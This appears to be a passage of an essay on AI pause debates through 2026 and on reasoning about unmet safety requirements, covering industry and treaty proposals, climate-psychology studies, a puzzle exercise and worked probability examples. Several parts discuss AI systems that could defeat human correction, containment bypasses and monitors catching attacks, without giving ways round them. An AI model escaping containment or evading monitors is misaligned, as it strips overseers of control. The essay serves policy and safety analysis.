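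These are reasons against pausing alone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if every company races, 22% if only Anthropic pauses, and 5% if they all pause. Anthropic would then be right not to pause alone, but everyone would have a strong reason to want a joint pause. If Anthropic couldn't arrange one, the risk would still be 20%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, separate from Anthropic's own plans, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. So in February the company admitted that it couldn't guarantee the required safeguards alone, but didn't argue that this made them unnecessary. The admission doesn't settle whether Anthropic is justified in carrying on, and "ought implies can" doesn't excuse the company, since it can always stop its own work.

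One could challenge its reasoning by disputing the 22%. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that a leading company accelerates the whole field. If Anthropic's absence slowed its rivals, a pause by Anthropic alone might reduce the danger to, say, 18% instead of raising it.

Critics also asked for promises that wouldn't require any company to pause alone. In March 2026, StopTheRace.ai planned a protest to ask each company to commit to stopping if every other company did. According to *Open Thread 424* on Astral Codex Ten, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy contained no explicit commitment. The objection that competitors would keep going doesn't apply to this promise, because Anthropic would have to stop only if they stopped too.

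*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company pause first. It would stop training more capable models, say so publicly, and move its staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would start training again. This limits the harm Anthropic feared, because the careless developers would set the pace only while the pause lasted.

Irving was replying to Alexander, who had argued against urging companies to stop on their own. As Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He worries that if the companies most concerned about alignment stop, the others will keep racing and people will be worse off. Alexander still takes the danger seriously, even though he thinks the best remedy is unlikely. Irving also disputes that getting a company to promise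 a conditional pause must be easier than getting it to promise an ordinary one. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped.

By November, Amodei was making a stronger claim than his company had in February. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

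In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. If Amodei thinks it wouldn't, his argument has to rest on the benefits of AI and on his belief that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects Anthropic to notice if it is false. The belief amounts to denying that a halt is needed. It may be true, but Amodei needs evidence for it other than the difficulty of arranging a halt.

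### How infeasible is it?

People who call a pause infeasible often picture one country stopping while the others carry on. Alexander made fun of this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue from March 2026. A supporter proposes a deal between America and China, and an opponent keeps answering that America can't pause by itself. The opponent ignores the better objections the supporter suggests, which are that China might not agree, that it might agree and then cheat, or that AI might be so beneficial that any pause would be foolish.

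Alexander wrote both parts, and some readers thought the opponent was a caricature. He replied in *Open Thread 427* that good objections exist but the public debate has mostly failed to reach them. The people he quotes do want a joint pause. The activist group Pause AI says its treaty would need China's signature, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that their goal isn't for one country to stop and fall behind.

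Researchers have done some work on the problem of cheating. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a scenario called Plan A, in which America and China regulate AI together. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also by Alexander, explains how the two countries would check on each other without needing to trust each other. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI systems would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either country halt them.

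Alexander compares these rules to existing rules for drugs like Xanax, and guesses that they would raise the price of chips by a few percent. But as he says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario shows an America that makes only good choices. This makes it better evidence that a deal could work than that anyone will sign one.

MIRI's researchers have proposed a stricter treaty, under which an international body would ban large training runs and restrict research. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous AI work from harmless work. Counting chips also wouldn't catch somebody who found a better algorithm and ran it on a few chips inspectors had missed.

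Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that a halt is infeasible on their book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* They aren't sure world leaders will come to believe in the danger, but they think a halt is realistic if leaders do. They cite the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as partial precedents for checking compliance. The nuclear comparison is clearly weak in one respect, because the main nuclear powers built their weapons before agreeing to limit them, while a halt would ask governments to give up something they don't yet have. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares do say that feasibility depends on whether leaders believe in the danger, and recent events give some idea of how far leaders have moved.

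In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the speed of AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

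In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. If he is right, a slowdown might be enough without the halt. Yudkowsky would not accept that, because he thinks people need far longer.

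Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. The ban might therefore be feasible even if the speed limit is not, though the ban would do little about a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

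The heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's proposal, but governments didn't. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the possibility that American antitrust law would stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Alberto concluded that "it ain't happening", but still examined Amodei's worries. He was right to, because whether a slowdown will happen is a separate question from whether the worries are justified.

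His forecast looked a little less certain by the end of the month. Axios reported that America and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and the heads of six technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. This went further than Trump's first response had suggested. But the accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force. Neither the accord nor the dialogue obliges anyone to slow down.

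Then at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a leading company can slow down a little without a treaty, even though Anthropic had warned in February about pausing alone. But gaining a year would take about nine such delays across the whole industry.

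Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the company's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the law he proposes. If a company trained a new leading model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of that research for about 12% of the time before its successor arrived, while the proposed legal minimum would keep it out for half to three quarters of that time.

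Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were giving them only partial access, partly to protect trade secrets. Inspectors will probably have more trouble getting access to a foreign country's data centres than evaluators had at companies that invited them.

By December 2026, governments had begun to talk, companies had accepted some outside scrutiny, and one company had delayed a model. None of these steps is close to an enforced international halt. They raise the probability of a modest slowdown more than that of a halt, and they change the estimate of the danger only to the extent that a slowdown actually happens.

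The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a plan for people to keep control of AI, which Mowshowitz describes in *Being Against Handoverism*. It would use monitoring and well-aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Barak admits that the plan needs a cap on the rate of AI progress, even though he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. He says that people will fail on the current path.

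## Why people assume the requirement away, and how to plan without doing so

Barak admits that his plan needs something he doesn't know how to get. Many people would find that uncomfortable. Some would respond by doubting the danger, and others by assuming that the missing thing will turn up. Psychologists have run experiments on the first response, and Raemon's puzzle exercise offers some informal evidence about the second.

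### When people dislike the remedy

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) argues that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it. Its main example is climate change, which Republicans in the United States doubt more than Democrats do. Campbell and Kay thought Republicans might be reacting less to the science than to government regulation, the remedy they hear about most.

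In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. The policy emphasised either a carbon tax or other regulation, or the free market, for example through innovative green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, 55% of Republicans who read about the free-market policy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The policy made no difference to whether Democrats believed it.

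Another study found a similar effect among people on the left. When the proposed remedy for violent home break-ins was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

These samples were small, with between 120 and 188 participants in each of the three experiments that Duke Today describes. If 30 Republicans read about each climate policy, the gap of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

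The Republicans' answers could also reflect distrust of the source, which can be reasonable. Someone who reads a temperature forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax may suspect that a political opponent wrote both, and so trust the forecast less. To separate this distrust from dislike of the tax, an experiment would have to measure both trust in the source and belief in the problem. *Controversy matters*, an experiment from 2017, gave people a newspaper article by a scientist about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, with a controversial remedy, an uncontroversial one, or none. It measured how credible readers found the scientist, but not whether they believed in the danger.

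Surveys can't settle the matter either. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed in climate change were more likely to support a climate policy, and that the link was stronger among Republicans than Democrats. They point out that disbelief might make people oppose the policy, or that opposing the policy might make them disbelieve.

Experiments on how to present environmental problems don't always replicate. In *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) repeated a study related to Campbell and Kay's. The original study, of 41 students in New York, found that people attached to the existing social system became more willing to help the environment after reading that doing so was patriotic and protected the American way of life.

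Kim and colleagues tested this on 567 American adults. They found no such effect on people's stated intentions, but did find one on signing petitions. Among people strongly attached to the system, 49% signed most of the petitions after the patriotic message, compared with 34% without it. Among those weakly attached, the message seemed to discourage signing, with 47% signing most of the petitions after it, compared with 61% without it. Further checks made both differences less certain.

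Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a much larger project, which compared climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message about protecting one's way of life raised belief in climate change by 0.85%, according to Kim and colleagues. This is a reason to expect that the true effect of changing the remedy is smaller than the 33 points between 55% and 22%, though the project used different messages and so didn't test that gap directly.

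### When there is no remedy to dislike

Campbell and Kay presented their participants with a remedy, whereas someone who makes the unmet-requirement argument about alignment has none and would probably be delighted to learn of a reliable method. Evidence about how people respond to a remedy they dislike isn't evidence that they respond the same way when they don't know of one.

An earlier pair of experiments comes closer, because it bears on how people react when a problem seems to have no solution. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg, 2011) proposes that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people can protect this belief by deciding the warnings are exaggerated. Feinberg and Robb Willer first tested 97 Berkeley undergraduates (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study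 Shows*). They then tested 45 people online, who thought they were doing an exercise in unscrambling sentences (Scientific American, *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*).

*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes the original result. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, a dire message reduced scepticism if it presented the problem as solvable and increased scepticism if it presented the problem as unsolvable. If the effect is real, telling such people that a danger is terrible and that nobody knows what to do about it could make them less likely to believe in it.

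But Willer and colleagues also say that psychologists disagree about whether dire and hopeful messages interact like this. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, review the experiments and find very mixed results. In some, frightening messages worked, including on conservatives, and in others hopeful ones worked better. In one experiment, an optimistic message gave people more hope but lowered their estimate of the risk and made them no keener to act.

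One of Raemon's readers thinks he sees the pattern in arguments about energy. He says almost everyone believes either that clean technology can soon support a modern standard of living or that global warming isn't a major problem, and almost nobody believes both or neither. The two beliefs are logically independent, and he suspects both are false. This is only one person's impression, but it's easy to see why the least popular combination would be that the problem is serious and that we can't fix it without getting much poorer.

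### Studies of attitudes to AI

*AI Risk Skepticism*, a 2021 catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, contains what looks like an example. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists "You can't control research or ban AI" alongside "Speed alone does not bring increased intelligence". The remark about speed is about how dangerous AI could become. The remark about bans is about a remedy, and it gives no reason to doubt the danger unless a danger without a remedy can't be real. (Someone who says it may mean only that there is no point in worrying.)

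*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) bears on this indirectly. It used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. As with climate policy, the causation behind any correlation could run in either direction, since people who dislike bans may convince themselves that the risk is small.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), by the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, suggests several reasons why warnings about extinction haven't led to lasting public action, including that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. People could react to the danger in these ways whatever the remedy was. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that apocalyptic warnings about AI don't distract people from its present harms, as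 Huber reports for the University of Zurich, but their study didn't vary the remedy.

Some doubters may have no motive for their doubt and may simply not have heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked about their familiarity with "scalable oversight", the field that tries to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check directly. Of the experts who were familiar with the term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI system off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about the field may change people's minds, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it.

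There is some evidence that people deny problems when they dislike the remedy, and weaker evidence that they do so when there seems to be no remedy. These studies contain little direct evidence about either reaction to AI.

Even strong evidence wouldn't show that a particular doubter was wrong. The Republicans in the climate experiment all read the same statement, so the remedy seems to have influenced some of them. But only climate research can show how much the planet will warm. Likewise, the people who played down break-ins may have been closer to the true figure than the people who didn't. Motives can also work the other way. Somebody who has always wanted governments to rein in technology companies may accept a danger too readily if that is the remedy.

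The experiments are more useful for checking your own opinions than for accusing other people of bias. If you find it hard to believe that AI is dangerous, you can imagine that the only way to make it safe was something you had wanted for years, such as much lower taxes. If the evidence then seems stronger, your opinion of the remedy was affecting how you read it.

### Nine guesses at a puzzle

The three junior researchers in Raemon's exercise only wanted to finish a level of a puzzle game and had no political reason to prefer one answer. Yet they made nine guesses with about 70% confidence, and all nine were wrong.

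After a failure, the third player lowered their confidence to 60% for one of the nine guesses. That changes the chance of nine failures from the earlier 1 in 50,000 to 0.3⁸ × 0.4, or about 1 in 38,000. The calculation assumes that the players were calibrated, so that things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and that their guesses were independent. It overstates the evidence because the guesses weren't independent. A player who had misunderstood the level could easily get all three wrong for the same reason. If you count only each player's first guess, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, which is unlikely but does happen now and then.

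There are other reasons for caution. Two of the players were new to the game, *Baba Is You*, which is famously unintuitive. They had also finished a couple of easy levels under the same rules, and the count of nine excludes those successes. However, a second informal trial with different people had similar results, and at least one player was 90% sure of a plan that failed.

The later group, which included several pessimists, did better. Besides the player who got the plan right first time, one got it wrong but had given it a suitably low probability of working. Another made three attempts, gave each about a 50% chance, and failed every time. A calibrated player would fail all three one time in eight, so this doesn't show that he was overconfident. He was still shaken, because even though he had expected surprises, they came from directions he hadn't thought of.

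The first three players knew that the level had a solution, but that didn't justify giving 70% to any one idea. Suppose ten assumptions would each make a level solvable, all equally plausible, and exactly one is true. A player who has thought of only one of them should give it 10%, even though the level is certainly solvable. Similarly, one experienced player says that when a puzzle looks impossible and he starts trying unlikely things, each works less than 10% of the time. On the last level of the game, he spent hours on a plan that was complete except for one obstacle he couldn't get past, but the solution was a different approach to the whole level.

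Another reader suggested a harder version of the exercise in which some levels have no solution. Players would have to write either a plan or a proof that no plan exists. This would be closer to the situation with superintelligence, since players couldn't assume that a level can be solved.

A critic of the exercise argued that if people reason badly about unfamiliar problems, we should distrust arguments for doom as well as plans for safety. Both do deserve some distrust. But someone replied that the players always erred towards assuming what their plans needed. So the exercise is strongest as evidence against assumptions people make mainly because their plans would fail without them. A pessimist's assumptions can have other faults, but the exercise wasn't designed to find them.

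### Amber assumes that Coral is wrong

Amber, the investor in MIRI's dialogue about merchant drones, openly assumes requirements away, as the puzzle players did without noticing. After hearing everything Coral thinks a secure project needs, she can't see how she could win, so she suggests assuming that everything Coral says is false. She reasons that if Coral is right, Amber will probably lose anyway, so any victories must come in worlds where Coral is wrong.

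Coral asks whether she says this often. Amber replies that she says it whenever her victory starts to seem unlikely enough.

Coral can just about imagine somebody doing this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption. Doing it repeatedly is "sheer madness", because the assumptions multiply. Suppose Amber assumes that Mr. Topaz will learn to think about security, that thieves will leave the drones alone for the first two years, and that customers will forgive a large theft. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is:

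0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Amber would be planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real. She might never notice, because each time she adds an assumption, she has already accepted the earlier ones.

Her reasoning also has a gap that Coral doesn't mention. It doesn't follow from "I'm unlikely to win if Coral is right" that most of Amber's victories happen when Coral is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Coral is right, in which case Amber has a 2% chance of success, perhaps by finding a much better person to run another company. If Coral is wrong, Amber's chance is 15%. Then:

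Coral is right and Amber wins: 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%

Coral is wrong and Amber wins: 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5%

More than half of Amber's chance of success comes from cases where Coral is right. If she planned only for cases where Coral is wrong, she would ignore most of that chance.

Later in the dialogue, Coral describes where this habit leads. She could turn her advice into something Mr. Topaz would enjoy hearing, which sounded related to security but required little of him and did nothing to protect the drones. He would agree to it, and Amber would feel she had solved the problem until the drones went on sale.

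### When it is sound to plan for success

Conditioning on success means planning only for the cases in which your plan could work. Raemon describes two versions among people who work on AI safety. Some say that if an assumption is false we're doomed, so we might as well act as if it's true. Others go further and persuade themselves that the assumption was never doubtful. Only the first version can be sound, because it is a decision about what to do and needn't change what anyone believes.

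Bridge players often plan on an assumption they think is unlikely. Suppose a player can make her contract only if the opponent on her left holds the king of spades. She should play as if he does, even if it's unlikely, because if he doesn't, she'll fail whatever she does. But she should still think it unlikely and refuse an even bet that he has the king.

Even in bridge, this works only if failing one way costs no more than failing another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the king is on her left. A bold play gains 100 points if it is there and loses 50 if it isn't, while a cautious play loses 10 points wherever the king is. On average the bold play gives:

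0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20

So the cautious play is better, although it can never win. If the bold play lost only 10 points when it failed, it would gain 12 points on average, and she should choose it.

So she may ignore the cases in which she can't win only if her choice makes no difference in them. A researcher choosing between two year-long experiments can reasonably assume there will be a year to do them in, since neither will help otherwise. But suppose a company is deciding whether to run an AI system that could defeat human correction. It can't ignore the possibility that no bypass works, because in that case running the system might kill everyone and leaving it off wouldn't. The claim that we're doomed anyway if there's no bypass is therefore false as long as somebody can still decide not to run the system.

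What she assumes also matters. She keeps every route open if she assumes "somehow this can be solved", but only one if she assumes "this can be solved because containment will hold". With the figures used earlier for the harder X, about 13% of the cases in which people succeed have no bypass, so anyone planning for success should still put some effort into X.

### Writing the belief down before the plan

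One way to stop a plan from changing your beliefs is to record the beliefs first. Amber doesn't see how her company could have a security plan before it knows what it will be securing, since the plan would turn out to be wrong. Coral agrees that it would, as all startups' business plans do, but says that writing one shows whether there is any way to succeed at all, which beliefs to test first, and "which results should set off alarms".

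For a disputed requirement, the record can start with P(N), the probability that no bypass is within reach, and P(K), the probability that somebody can get X in time. It should also define X and "in time", or people will change the definitions later to suit the plan. It helps if somebody who isn't in charge of the plan makes the estimates, or at least writes down a separate set.

The earlier formula, P(S) = 1 − P(N) × (1 − P(K)), then gives the chance that the problem is solvable in time. An awful alternative doesn't justify setting that chance to 1.

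Next comes the division of effort. People can work on X, look for a bypass, or try to get more time, and each changes the numbers differently:

| | P(N) | P(K) | P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| X becomes easier to get | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| A bypass becomes likelier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| People gain some time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Raising P(K) from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts P(S) from 0.46 to 0.70 without anyone having to believe that X is unnecessary. The row for extra time is more modest, but time helps with both X and a bypass, which is useful when you don't know which will work. (How to get that time is mostly a political question, and nobody should assume that it's free.)

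The formula also shows how much each improvement raises P(S). With P(N) at 0.6, every percentage point added to P(K) raises P(S) by 0.6 of a point. With P(K) at 0.1, every point taken off P(N) raises it by 0.9. So the more hopeless X looks, the more it's worth searching for a way around it. The unmet-requirement argument has this sensible idea behind it, but people who make the argument treat a reason to look for a bypass as a reason to think that one exists.

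The right choice also depends on how much progress the money buys. Suppose researchers could spend ten million dollars either on X, which would add 4 points to P(K), or on a bypass, which would take 2 points off P(N). Spending it on X would add 4 × 0.6, or 2.4 points, to P(S), and spending it on a bypass would add 2 × 0.9, or 1.8 points, so the first ten million should go to X. But if that finishes the easy work on X, and the next ten million would add only 2 more points to P(K), spending it on X would add only 1.2 points to P(S), and it should go to the bypass. For this reason, most sensible plans will fund both.

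Coral's point about odds helps in deciding which projects deserve the effort. As the first section showed, help that multiplies the odds of success by five raises a project's chance from 15% to about 47%, but a project with odds of a million to one against is still hopeless. The same help would raise a 90% chance to about 98%, a gain of 8 points instead of 32, so help is worth most in the middle of the range. If P(K) is 0.1, multiplying the odds by five raises it to about 0.36, and reaching 0.5 would take a factor of nine.

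This is a good reason to give up on some projects, as Coral advises, but only if the estimate is reliable. Few people can tell odds of a million to one from odds of a thousand to one. Suppose Amber thinks there is a 1% chance that Coral has badly misjudged Mr. Topaz, and that his project has a 15% chance of success. Helping him would then raise the overall chance of success from about 0.15% to 0.47%, and nearly all of that gain comes from the possibility that Coral is wrong. So Amber may have a reason to help him even though she believes Coral is almost certainly right, provided she has nothing better to do with her time and the help does no harm elsewhere.

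Entering a race to make it safer might do harm. Amber considers getting investors to fund a safer rival to Mr. Topaz, but Coral warns that he could respond by rushing his own drones to market. An AI company that enters a race for this reason should ask whether its rivals will speed up, and account for that as well as the benefits when it estimates P(K) and P(N).

### Deciding in advance what would end the plan

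The puzzle players always had a new assumption ready when the last one failed. The best protection against this is to write down, before there is a failure to explain away, which result would end the plan.

Suppose a team is relying on a method of containment, the only bypass it knows of, and gives it a 40% chance of working. It arranges for outsiders to attack the containment. The team thinks that a method that really works would survive the attack 90% of the time, and that one that doesn't would survive 30% of the time. If the outsiders break it, the chance that the method works is:

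0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.04 / 0.46 = 0.09

P(N) is now 0.91 and P(K) is still 0.1, so P(S) has fallen from 0.46 to 0.18. If the method passes the test instead, the chance that it works rises to 67%, P(N) falls to 0.33, and P(S) rises to 0.70. The team can work out both sets of numbers before the test and agree to move its people to X or to getting more time if the method fails.

The result also has to measure what the team ultimately needs. Raemon describes strategy games in which a player gains ten units of strength, feels that things are going well, and then reaches a stage that needs a hundred more. Similarly, a monitor can catch more attacks every year and never become good enough. If the team instead requires it to catch 999 attacks in 1,000 by June, they can find out that it falls short.

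People can still abandon a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for example, and may have been right to, since a rule made in 2023 can be a bad one by 2026. But planners can specify in advance who may change a rule and what they must publish when they do. This would make it harder for a company that is about to fail a test to drop the rule and claim it has learned something new.

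Raemon is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if each one were false. The containment team might answer that they would work on alignment, support a slowdown, or conclude that their company shouldn't build the system. If the outsiders break the containment, somebody on the team will probably say that the attack was unrealistic and that the next version has a 70% chance of holding. They may have a good argument, but it has to raise the chance from 9%, which was the estimate after the last test.
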